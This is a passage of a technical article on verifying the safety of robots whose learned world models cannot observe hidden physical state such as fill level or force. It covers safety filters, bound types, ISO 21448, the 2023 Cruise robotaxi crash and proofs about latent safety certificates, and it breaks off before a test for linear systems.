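# Safety verification for robots whose learned world models cannot observe hidden physical state

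## Learned world models, hidden state and the meaning of a safety bound

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The robot can use it to compare several possible movements and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Engineers train the model on recordings, mostly camera video together with the commands the robot received, so nobody has to write equations for rice, cloth or an open bag of sweets. However, the model contains only what training extracted from those recordings, and cameras don't capture much of what makes a movement harmful, such as the force of a grip, the contents of a container or a person behind a shelf. These are examples of hidden state, which is any physical quantity or object that affects the outcome of an action but that the robot does not observe or its model does not represent.

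Verifying the safety of such a robot means establishing a bound, which is a statement that harm cannot occur, or occurs at most at some rate, as long as certain assumptions hold. Good predictions alone do not establish a bound. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a driving model that can learn that collisions go along with poor visibility. But an engineer who has to justify deploying the vehicle needs to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse, and under which conditions that answer stops holding.

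### How a world model works

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, write the parts in three short formulas:

$$z=\mathcal{E}(o),\qquad z'\sim f(z,a),\qquad r=\ell(z).$$

Here $o$ is an observation, usually one or more camera images, and $a$ is an action, such as a small displacement of the gripper. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the observation into the latent state $z$, a list of numbers that summarizes it. In simulation, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) compressed colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, which hold 49,152 numbers, into latent states of 544. The latent dynamics $f$ predict the next latent state $z'$ from the present one and the action. The sign $\sim$ is used because some models draw $z'$ from a probability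 distribution, while others compute a single value. The failure classifier $\ell$ is a small extra network trained on recorded moments that people or scripts have labelled safe or unsafe. Training pushes $r$ below zero for the unsafe ones.

To look several steps ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The field calls the resulting chain of latent states an imagined rollout. Planning is then a search over rollouts. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, encode a picture of the desired end result as $z_g$ and look for the action sequence whose last predicted latent state lies closest to it:

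$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \lVert \hat z_T - z_g\rVert^2 .$$

Their search uses the cross-entropy method, which draws many random action sequences, keeps those that end nearest the goal, draws new ones around them and repeats. A robot that plans this way usually executes only the start of the best sequence, then takes a new image and plans again. A safety check can reuse the same rollout by applying the classifier to every predicted latent state. This approach has a weakness unrelated to hidden state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors accumulate over a rollout, and that an optimizer can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

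World models differ mainly in where the encoder comes from. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation of Dreamer, a recurrent model that carries a memory from step to step and combines it with each new image. Dreamer trains a policy on imagined trajectories, so it needs no search at run time. DINO-WM takes its encoder unchanged from the pretrained image network DINOv2 and learns only the dynamics. Joint-embedding models learn by predicting the latent representation of missing parts of a video rather than the pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used one to plan picking and placing for robot arms in two laboratories, after training its action-dependent part on less than 62 hours of robot video.

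In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a joint-embedding model with an 8-billion-parameter predictor on data from 12 kinds of robot. They found that rollout error falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows, and that success on a real robot arm rises with model size. The experiment gives no reason to expect hidden-state problems to shrink along the same curve, because the team enlarged the predictor and held the encoder fixed. If the encoder assigns the same numbers to a full container and an empty one, a predictor of any size receives the same input for both, and the error measure doesn't reflect the difference until the contents spill.

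The training objective does not reliably preserve the missing quantity either. Assran and colleagues consider it an advantage of joint embedding that the model focuses on the predictable aspects of a scene and ignores unpredictable detail, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. This seems sensible for planning a grasp, but the contents of a closed container are also unpredictable from video, and the objective does not treat them as more important than leaves. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, constructed linear systems in which the loss reaches its minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction of the physical state, meaning every direction in which a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. Because the retained quantities evolve independently of the discarded ones, the model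 predicts its own latent state perfectly even when deviations in the physical system are growing.

### One image, two bottles

Kim and colleagues built a set-up in which a robot arm with a camera on its wrist holds an opaque bottle above a plate. The bottle is either empty or full of rice, and the camera image is the same in both cases. Rice on the plate counts as a failure. When the task controller outputs a command to tilt the bottle, the arm should keep a full bottle upright, but tilting an empty one is harmless and blocking the tilt only stops the work.

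A rule that relies only on an image cannot distinguish two physical states that produce the same image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) states this as a proposition. Let $g(x)$ be the observation that a physical state $x$ produces. If $g(x)=g(x')$, then the latent states are also equal, so any rule that reads only the latent state and the proposed action gives the same decision for $x$ and $x'$. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the rule gives the wrong decision for one of them.

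The same proposition separates information that the observation lacks from information that the encoder drops, and the two need different repairs. In a navigation task that Mootz and colleagues use, a push sends a ball into a block in one scene and safely past it in another, and the scenes differ only in where the block sits. The image contains that difference, so if an encoder loses it, a second encoder trained on safety labels can recover it. A second encoder can't help with the opaque bottle because the observation lacks the necessary information. The robot needs a different observation, which could come from a tactile sensor in the gripper, a weight estimate from the motors, or an earlier frame that shows someone filling the bottle, if the model's memory reaches back that far.

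Kim and colleagues call the bottle an example of a prediction gap, because the camera shows a spill only once it happens. Their example of an estimation gap is a pan of wax on a hotplate, where a colour image does not reliably show whether the wax is already too hot. In their hardware tests, both gaps caused camera-only models to make serious errors.

### An uncertain variable and a missing one

Roboticists have dealt with unobserved quantities for decades. In the older methods, a designer first lists the variables that make up the state, such as the arm's joint angles, their velocities and the mass in the bottle. A state estimator such as the Kalman filter then maintains a best guess for each variable and a measure of its uncertainty. Even if the mass is poorly known, it is a named variable with a range that an engineer can inspect, widen, or narrow by adding a sensor. Kim and colleagues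 call this a situation of known unknowns.

A learned latent state has no such list. Training may or may not have produced numbers that vary with the fill level. If it has not, the model contains no estimate of the fill level whose uncertainty could be inspected, and the latent state can still look definite. Kim and colleagues call this an unknown unknown. A deterministic predictor like RoboJEPA's returns one future for the tilt, even if half the bottles in its training data were full. A model that samples its predictions can return spills in some rollouts and clean tilts in others. This is better, but the proportions reflect the bottles in the training data and may have little to do with the bottle in the gripper.

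The standard mathematical model for acting without seeing the full state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple

$$(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O).$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. For the bottle, $S$ contains "upright and full" and "upright and empty" as separate states, and each camera observation is equally likely in both. The robot cannot observe $s$ directly, so it acts on a belief $b$, a probability distribution over $S$ that it updates with each action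 and observation. An action can therefore be worth taking for the information it provides. For example, a robot that measures load can lift the bottle before deciding whether to tilt it.

World-model research sometimes uses the term POMDP without defining states. Zhou and colleagues describe their setting as a POMDP but define it by $(\mathcal{O},\mathcal{A},p)$: observations, actions, and a distribution over the next observation given the past ones. This is enough for reaching a goal shown in an image, but it leaves no variable for a hidden safety-relevant fact, such as whether a bottle is full. Wang and colleagues describe the latent state as a learned statistic of what the robot has observed and done. They note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe, so a latent state can be sufficient for the task but not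 for safety.

### Failure set, fallback and filter

A safety claim needs a definition of harm in terms of physical states. The failure set $\mathcal{F}\subset S$ contains the physical states that count as harm or damage, here every state with rice on the plate. Staying out of $\mathcal{F}$ takes some foresight, because from some states outside it, no action can prevent failure. Nakamura and colleagues call the larger set, which contains both these states and $\mathcal{F}$, the unsafe set. In their example, after a sharp enough pull on the closed end of an open bag of sweets, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next, although none has left the bag yet.

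The latent counterpart of $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of latent states with $\ell(z)<0$, which need not match $\mathcal{F}$. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution to the control problem ensures only that the robot does as much as it can to avoid failure within its own representation of the world.

The nominal policy is the controller that does the task. A safety filter checks each action it proposes and, if the action looks too dangerous, corrects it or switches to a fallback policy. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a filter consists of the fallback policy, a monitor that judges each proposed action, and an intervention scheme that overrides the rejected ones. The filtered robot stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a region where the fallback policy can keep it safe, the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor, and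 the fallback's own actions pass.

Each of these conditions refers to the physical state. For the pouring arm, freezing is a poor fallback because a full bottle that stops halfway through a tilt keeps pouring. Returning the bottle upright works if the monitor intervenes early enough, and how early depends on the fill level. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly requires a filter to have not only a correct optimization but also fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, and corrective actions that the robot can carry out.

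### What a bound can mean

"The robot is safe" can stand for at least three mathematical statements, and hidden state enters each of them differently.

To establish a worst-case bound, the engineer lists every value the hidden quantity might take and proves that none of them leads to failure. The proof does not require estimates of how often each value occurs, but it assumes that the true value is in the set. With the set {empty, full}, the arm must treat every bottle as full. The bound then holds, but the arm does not tilt empty bottles either. If someone fills the bottle with a fine powder that runs out at a shallower tilt than rice, the true state is outside the set and the proof no longer applies.

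When the filter reads only a latent state, the engineer does not get to choose this set freely. It has to include all reachable physical states that the encoder maps to the same $z$, a collection known as the fiber of $z$. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, define a certificate accordingly. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety margin, negative in failure, and let $R$ be the set of reachable states. A function $\phi$ of the latent state is a certificate only if

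$$\phi(z)\ \le\ \inf\{\,h(x) : \mathcal{E}(x)=z,\ x\in R\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the latent state that $x$ produces through its observation. In words, $\phi$ may never rate a latent state as safer than the worst physical state behind it. This is harsher than the usual allowance for estimation error. A better sensor shrinks the error around a state estimate. The encoder alone fixes the fiber, which can be unbounded, and better sensing does nothing to it unless the encoder changes as well.

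A probability bound under a model weighs the possibilities instead. For a belief $b$ and an action $a$, it requires

$$\sum_{s\in S} b(s)\,P(\text{failure}\mid s,a)\ \le\ \delta ,$$

with $\delta$ the tolerated risk. Suppose a certain tilt spills rice with probability 0.95 from a full bottle and never from an empty one. If the belief gives a full bottle a probability of 0.10, the risk is 0.095. If in fact half the bottles in that kitchen are full, the risk of the same tilt is 0.475, and the calculation contains no warning of the mistake. This kind of bound assumes that the hidden quantity appears among the states, that the belief assigns it the right probabilities, and that the failure probabilities are right as well. Kaelbling and colleagues take a complete and correct model of the world as given. A learned model rarely comes with one, and a failure probability of 0.1 from a classifier on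 the latent state is no substitute for a belief of 0.1 about the bottle.

The remaining option is a statistical bound from trials, which does not require naming the hidden quantity. Engineers collect examples of unsafe actions, compute the filter's danger score for each, and set the threshold so that the filter would have accepted only a small share of them. If the old examples and a new unsafe action are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the filter accepts the new action with probability at most $\delta$. Kim and colleagues calibrated the pouring arm this way, with 50 recorded spills and a target of 12 percent. As Mootz and colleagues stress in their study of conservatism, the bound also holds for a poor classifier, but such a classifier typically refuses more safe actions.

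Exchangeability requires the hidden state to vary among unsafe actions in use as it did in the trials, so calibration with rice supports no conclusion about water. The probability is an average over calibration sets and new cases, so it gives no guarantee for a particular bottle. The bound limits the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts, not the share of pours that end in a spill. If the nominal policy proposes 1,000 tilts and the miss rate is 12 percent, the filter accepts an average of 12 unsafe tilts when 100 of the 1,000 are unsafe and 120 when all of them are.

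Safety arguments can combine these bounds. For instance, trials can determine how large a model error a worst-case proof must allow for, and the result then depends on exchangeability as well as on the proof. None of the three bounds reliably covers a hidden quantity that nobody thought of. The worst-case set and the belief both leave it out, and trials cover it only if it happened to vary among the test bottles as it does among the bottles in the kitchen.

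## Listing the hidden quantities and defining failure

Verification starts with a list of hidden quantities, because a bound can easily miss one that nobody has named. Engineers do better to build the list by working back from possible harms than by starting from the sensors, because sensor data sheets cover only what the robot can measure.

### From a harm to a hidden quantity

The procedure has four steps:

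1. State each harm as a condition on the physical world, with a threshold and an instrument that could check it.
2. Name the physical quantities that decide whether an action leads to the harm.
3. For each quantity, ask whether the robot's sensors show it while there is still time to act, show it only after the failure, or never show it.
4. Do the same for the fallback policy, starting from the situations in which it would take over.

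The definition of failure affects which hazards the filter learns to prevent. Kim and colleagues counted a pour as a spill when more than five grains of rice had visibly left the bottle, and they counted wax as overheated above 72 °C. They labeled the wax recordings with a thermal camera, marking a moment as unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the thermal image passed the level that corresponds to 72 °C. An average can stay below the limit while one spot exceeds it, so these labels don't train the filter to prevent hot spots. If hot spots matter, the definition has to change before training. For contact with people, the thresholds are force limits, discussed below with barrier functions.

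The quantity used to define a harm often differs from the quantities that determine whether it happens. A spill is defined by grains on the plate, but whether one occurs depends on the fill level and the tilt. Overheating is defined by the wax's temperature, but it depends partly on the heat stored in the pan, which can keep melting the wax after the arm lifts the pan off the hotplate.

The third step separates the two gaps that Kim and colleagues illustrate with the wax and the bottle. An estimation gap exists when the observations do not show whether the robot is in the failure set now. A prediction gap exists when a failure is visible once it happens but the robot cannot foresee it from the observations. In its strictest form, with $g(x)$ again the observation that a physical state $x$ produces, an estimation gap means that there are two reachable states with

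$$g(x)=g(x'),\qquad x\in\mathcal{F},\qquad x'\notin\mathcal{F}.$$

In a prediction gap, the observation always determines whether the state is in $\mathcal{F}$. However, two states outside $\mathcal{F}$ produce the same observation, and the same actions take only one of them into $\mathcal{F}$. For a model with memory, both definitions must use the whole history of observations and actions instead of $g(x)$. Real gaps are often partial. For example, wax above the limit has often begun to melt visibly, so a colour image gives some information about the temperature but does not determine it.

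The two gaps differ in whether the robot's own video shows the failure. Recordings of full bottles show spills, which people can label from the video, but the model may still fail to predict the next spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, Kim and colleagues' camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. A model with an added tactile sensor did so once. With an estimation gap, the video doesn't show the failure, so the labels have to come from another instrument, as they did for the wax.

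Timing also matters in the third step. A tactile sensor in the gripper can detect that a bottle is full once the arm has lifted it, which is early enough to prevent a spill but too late to decide whether the grip can hold the weight.

The table applies the procedure to two robots. One is the arm, whose only sensor is a colour camera on its wrist. The other is an imaginary warehouse cart with a forward-facing camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

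| Hidden quantity | Harm the arm can cause | What the arm's camera shows | Harm the cart can cause | What the cart's sensors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | The gripper cracks the bottle | The crack, once it has formed (prediction gap) | The cart presses a person against a wall | The contact at most, never the force (estimation gap) |
| Load mass | A bottle too heavy for the grip falls | The fall (prediction gap) | A heavy load lengthens braking and the cart hits a shelf | The late stop, as it happens (prediction gap) |
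| Friction | An oily bottle slips out | The slip (prediction gap) | The wheels skid on a film of water | The skid (prediction gap), though a large puddle may show in time |
| Temperature | Wax in a pan overheats | Some melting, not the temperature (estimation gap) | Chilled medicine on board gets too warm | Nothing (estimation gap) |
| Fill level | Rice spills from an opaque bottle | The spill (prediction gap) | Liquid in a half-full tank surges in a turn and tips the cart | The tipping (prediction gap) |
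| People or objects out of sight | The arm strikes a hand behind the bottle | Nothing while the bottle blocks the view (estimation gap) | The cart hits someone who steps out from behind a shelf, or drives over someone lying under it | The person stepping out, perhaps too late (prediction gap); nothing of the person underneath (estimation gap) |

The procedure considers each harm separately because contact force and hidden people both appear under both gaps. An engineer who thought only about bottles might list contact force as visible afterwards, which would be wrong for the person at the wall. The entries also depend on the equipment. When Kim and colleagues gave the arm's filter a thermal camera as well as the colour camera, the arm lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials.

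### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though every part works as designed. An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronics and assumes that the function itself is safe as specified. The first example of a cause in ISO 21448 is a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly, and the standard notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

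The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a front radar's limited range. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers required. Either kind can stay harmless until a triggering condition activates it, as when an emergency braking system encounters a road sign and mistakes it for a vehicle.

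The same terms apply to the pouring arm. The camera cannot see through the bottle, which is a performance insufficiency. If the requirements allow the arm to tilt the bottle before the fill level is known, they are insufficient too. A full bottle is the triggering condition. A better sensor alone would not fix the requirements, because the controller still would not have to use the reading.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but ISO is drafting a counterpart for earth-moving machinery. ISO is also preparing a second edition of ISO 21448. The Serbian standards institute ISS gives 3 July 2026 as the start date of the working-draft study.

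The standard also covers hazards that nobody has listed. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), a manufacturer has to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and, for unknown ones, show by statistical testing that the remaining risk meets a criterion fixed in advance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the overall method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

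Reichenbächer and colleagues report that a risk estimate must account for the fact that the probability of a triggering condition usually depends on the scenario. Perhaps one bottle in ten in a kitchen is full, but people ask a robot to pour from the bottles that have something in them. The bottle could then be full in far more than a tenth of the robot's tilts.

The standard suggests searching for unknown scenarios by varying the relevant parameters systematically or at random. This can find dangerous combinations of parameters that someone has already listed. A laboratory could test a thousand bottles of random size, colour and position and learn nothing about spills if all were empty. Tests in ordinary use are more likely to reveal a missing parameter, because conditions there vary in ways the engineers never thought of, but the tests have to run long enough to include rare conditions.

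### The fallback needs the same list

Some physical consequences of a fallback policy's actions also depend on hidden state. In the wax experiment, the nominal policy left the pan on the hotplate, and the filter was supposed to take over and lift it. The camera-only filter typically took over before the wax reached the limit, but its learned fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. For one recorded lift, the camera-only model predicted that lifting would cause overheating. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how to prevent the failure.

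A vehicle's fallback is usually meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", which ISO defines as a vehicle state that reduces risk when the trip cannot continue. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the risk in this state need not be minimal. The crash it analyzes is a severe example.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to carry out the technical investigation and published it in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The public version is heavily redacted in places, but it gives the sequence of events to a fraction of a second.

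A driverless Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Until that impact, the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Within a second of that impact, its classification of the pedestrian became intermittent, and it last recognized her 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It braked because it detected occupied space ahead, and struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

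Exponent concluded that this collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's own calculation that a brake command at the moment she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, would have prevented it. There is no such dispute about the movement that followed. Exponent states that an alert human driver would have found out what had happened before driving on.

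After an impact, the software estimated which side of the car had been struck, using the objects it had tracked just before. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could barely detect her, with only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software reject the spot, so the car moved off again after stopping for less than a tenth of a second. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

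Pulling over makes sense for a car that is blocking traffic, unless someone is trapped underneath, because any forward movement can add to their injuries. The safety of the manoeuvre therefore depended on where the struck person was, and the software had her location wrong. Exponent explains that the software's intermittent classification of her did not contribute to the decision to pull over, because the software treated every struck object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

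This was an estimation gap for the lidar data alone, but not for the car as a whole, because the pedestrian's lower legs were visible to a side camera the entire time. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them, so the processing lost information that the observations contained, much as an encoder can drop a visible block.

Applying step four of the procedure to "pull over after a collision" would have required identifying what determines whether the manoeuvre does harm. One factor is whether anyone is under the car or touching it, which the lidar cannot establish at close range. Koopman concludes from the crash that the car must not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. Waiting could have supplied the missing information. Remote staff connected to the car's video within five seconds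 of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A search for such faults would have missed the hazard, and Koopman cites the case as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies. Cruise's car used a learned model to predict the paths of explicitly tracked objects, so investigators could later establish which position was wrong. A robot that plans in a latent state may have no explicit object positions to inspect.

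### Signs of an incomplete list

The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, so one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. This put the car into a degraded mode that finally brought it to a halt, although the software never identified the cause. A discrepancy that no listed quantity explains is a typical sign that the list is incomplete. For the pouring arm, it could be a motor that works harder than an empty bottle requires, or two recordings with matching images and commands of which only one ends in a spill. Engineers can search their logs for such pairs. They can also watch how people use the robot. If kitchen staff shake every bottle before handing it over, they are checking something that the robot doesn't.

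Estimation gaps are harder to notice this way because the robot's recordings look the same whether or not the harm occurred. Evidence has to come from damage reports, complaints or a temporary extra sensor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they worked in controlled settings where they could choose what to hide, and that the gaps are harder to find in more complex settings.

A clean safety record is weak evidence that the list of hidden quantities is complete. The crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in more than five million miles. Koopman reports that staff called the demand to track a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". He warns against letting developers' sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety work.

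No procedure can prove that a list of hidden quantities is complete, because the evidence may be the same whether or not something is missing. Suppose an engineer's tests have found no effect from any unlisted quantity. The list may be complete, or static charge may make a certain powder, which no test has used, creep out of its bottle at a shallow tilt. Any method that relies only on the evidence gives the same answer in both cases, so if the answer is that the list is complete, it is wrong in the second case. Only an assumption about physics can rule out the second case, and that assumption may itself be mistaken.

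The hidden quantities in a simulator can be listed completely, because its programmers wrote down every variable it contains. A list that is complete for a simulated kitchen can still omit hidden quantities in the real one. ISO makes a related point in a note to its definitions, stating that a scene that includes everything can exist only in simulation, while real vehicles perceive an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of it.

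ISO 21448 therefore requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. The evaluation may need revision when a previously unidentified hazard is found or an assumption about the environment changes. A safety case for the pouring arm can likewise name the events that should prompt a review of the list of hidden quantities, such as an unexplained spill or a delivery of bottles from a new supplier.

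## When hidden state rules out any safety guarantee

A safety guarantee can still be possible when a quantity is hidden. An arm that treats every opaque bottle as full won't spill rice, and an encoder that drops the colour of the plate loses nothing relevant to safety. But some encoders rule out any guarantee, however good the rest of the software is, and it is worth identifying these cases before training and calibrating a filter.

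In *Latent Safety Filters* (October 2026), Mootz and colleagues determined when a safety certificate exists and how much it guarantees. A certificate is a function $\phi(z)$ that never exceeds the true safety margin $h(x)$ of any reachable state $x$ in the fiber of $z$.

### A perfect model of an unsafe system

The impossibility proof consists of one small system with two coordinates, which change at the rates

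$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2+u,\qquad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2+b\,x_1 .$$

Here $u$ is the robot's action and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The encoder keeps only the first coordinate, so $z=x_1$. The hidden coordinate $x_2$ tends to die away if $a$ is positive and to grow if $a$ is negative. The true safety margin is

$$h = (1-x_1)-\ell\,x_2,\qquad \ell>0,$$

so a larger $x_2$ is more dangerous. One can picture $x_2$ as the excess temperature of a reacting mixture that heats up faster the hotter it gets, while a camera follows only the position $x_1$ of its container.

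Now set $c=0$, $a=-1$ and $\ell=0.5$, and let the controller do nothing. Two runs start at $x_1=0$. In the first, $x_2$ stays at 0 and the margin stays at 1. In the second, $x_2$ starts at 0.1 and the margin is $1-0.05\,e^{t}$. It falls below zero after 3 time units and reaches about −1,100 after 10. The encoder outputs $z=0$ throughout both runs.

The latent model $\dot z=u$ is exact for this system. Its prediction error is zero in both runs, and the natural latent safety function, $1-z$, stays at 1. A certificate's value at $z=0$ would have to be at most −1,100, and lower still a moment later. This upper limit keeps falling without bound, so no certificate exists.

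Three properties of the discarded coordinate cause this failure together:

- It is unobservable, meaning that it never influences the latent state.
- It is unstable, so small differences in it grow.
- True safety is unbounded below along the fiber: among the reachable states behind one latent state, some are worse than any limit one could name.

Hidden state no longer rules out a safety guarantee for this system if any one of these conditions fails. If $c$ is not zero, the hidden coordinate affects the motion of $z$, and software can reconstruct it as $x_2=(\dot z-u)/c$. If $a$ is positive and $x_1$ stays bounded, $x_2$ stays within a finite band. If the harm levels off as $x_2$ grows, a cautious certificate is possible even though $x_2$ remains hidden and unstable. Mootz and colleagues replace $x_2$ in the margin with $\tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds 1. The function $(1-z)-\ell$ is then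 a certificate, and with $\ell=0.5$ the robot is safe as long as it keeps $z$ at or below 0.5.

The last of the three properties is an idealization, because a real mixture's temperature is limited. A certificate will therefore almost always exist for a physical robot, but it may be useless. If the true margin never falls below −1,000, the constant function −1,000 is a valid certificate, and a filter that requires a non-negative value will reject every action. In practice, the engineer needs to know how low the certificate has to be, which the positive half of the theory, described below, gives.

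### Why monitoring the latent state does not help

A common safeguard is a runtime monitor, software that raises an alarm when predictions go wrong or latent states look unfamiliar. In the two runs above, the histories of latent states and actions are identical. Any monitor that computes its output from those histories must give the same output in both runs, even though only one is safe. This holds even if the monitor has unlimited memory, tracks prediction error, or has its alarm threshold recalibrated.

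Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already proved, in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, that a safety function verified in latent space can carry over to the physical system. Their theorem requires that no unsafe physical state maps into the certified latent region. The example does not contradict the theorem, because every latent state in the example has an unsafe physical state that maps to it, so no such region exists. Checking only the model error, and not this requirement, would miss the problem.

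The remedy has to come from upstream of the monitor, through a different encoder, a different sensor, or sometimes a different action. Mootz and colleagues call two states indistinguishable when they produce the same latent history under the robot's present policy, so an action that this policy never takes might still separate them. For example, an arm could shake a closed bottle and measure how its joints lag behind the command. In linear systems a different action doesn't help, because an input separates two states only if every input does.

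### What a lossy encoder can still guarantee

When the fiber is not catastrophic, Mootz and colleagues prove that true safety is at least the latent value minus two margins. The latent safety function $\phi$ must be a control barrier function, meaning that it is non-negative on a safe region and decreases slowly enough for the system to stay there. On the latent model, $\phi$ must satisfy $\dot\phi\ge-\alpha\phi$ for some positive rate $\alpha$.

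The first margin pays for model error and comes from Lutkus and colleagues. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between the true motion of the latent state and the predicted motion, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $\phi$. On the real system, the error can lower $\phi$ by at most $L\gamma$ per unit of time beyond what the model predicts:

$$\dot\phi\ \ge\ -\alpha\,\phi-L\gamma .$$

Once $\phi$ has fallen to $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero and $\phi$ can fall no further. The margin is therefore $\sigma_\gamma=L\gamma/\alpha$.

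This margin can be too large to be useful. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, simulated a drone carrying a hanging load through a gate. Their filter takes the worst case over a bounded set of possible states instead of using a single estimate. The drone got through without a collision in 5 of 5 attempts, compared with 1 of 5 with the single estimate and 2 of 5 with a fixed safety margin. But the largest model error was 2.46, and once they subtracted the corresponding allowance, all three safety conditions had negative margins, from −0.67 to −2.33. The formal guarantee therefore did not apply to the drone. The set also covers only errors in a state estimate, not different states that the encoder merges.

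Those merged states need the second margin, the fiber defect. For each latent state, pick one reachable state $x_z$ in its fiber as a reference. The defect is the largest drop in true safety from the reference to any other reachable state in the fiber:

$$D(z)=\sup_{x}\,\bigl(h(x_z)-h(x)\bigr).$$

If $\phi(z)\le h(x_z)$ holds on every reachable fiber and the defect never exceeds some finite $\bar D$, then a system that starts with $\phi\ge-\sigma_\gamma$ satisfies at all times

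$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ \phi(z(t))-D(z(t))\ \ge\ -(\sigma_\gamma+\bar D).$$

The right-hand side is negative, so the inequality alone permits violations up to a known size. To rule them out, the designer has to tighten the filter by the sum of the two margins and then verify the barrier condition again at the new boundary, where it may no longer hold.

In the two-variable system, the defect can grow while the latent value stays constant. Mootz and colleagues set $b=1$, $\ell=0.5$, $c=0$ and $u=0$, start every run at $x_1=0.5$, and let $x_2$ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier $1-z$ then stays at 0.5. The visible coordinate pushes the hidden one towards $0.5/a$, so the largest value that $x_2$ reaches or approaches is the larger of 0.8 and $0.5/a$.

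| Stability $a$ of the hidden coordinate | Latent barrier | Largest $x_2$ | Fiber defect | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | no limit | infinite | no limit |

Worst-case safety crosses zero at $a=0.5$, where the hidden coordinate is still stable. Stability makes the defect finite but does not ensure that it is small enough for a safety guarantee.

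Computing the defect directly requires knowing the reachable states. Mootz and colleagues also give a bound that requires only the rate at which hidden differences shrink, the strength of the push on the hidden coordinates and the size of their starting range. For the row with $a=0.8$, the bound is 1.425, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. An overestimate this large can make a safe system look unsafe, so a poor result from this bound does not prove that the system is unsafe.

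### A test for linear systems

If the robot's dynamics are linear, $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ with $z=Cx$, an engineer can settle the matter before training a policy or a barrier. The test has three steps:

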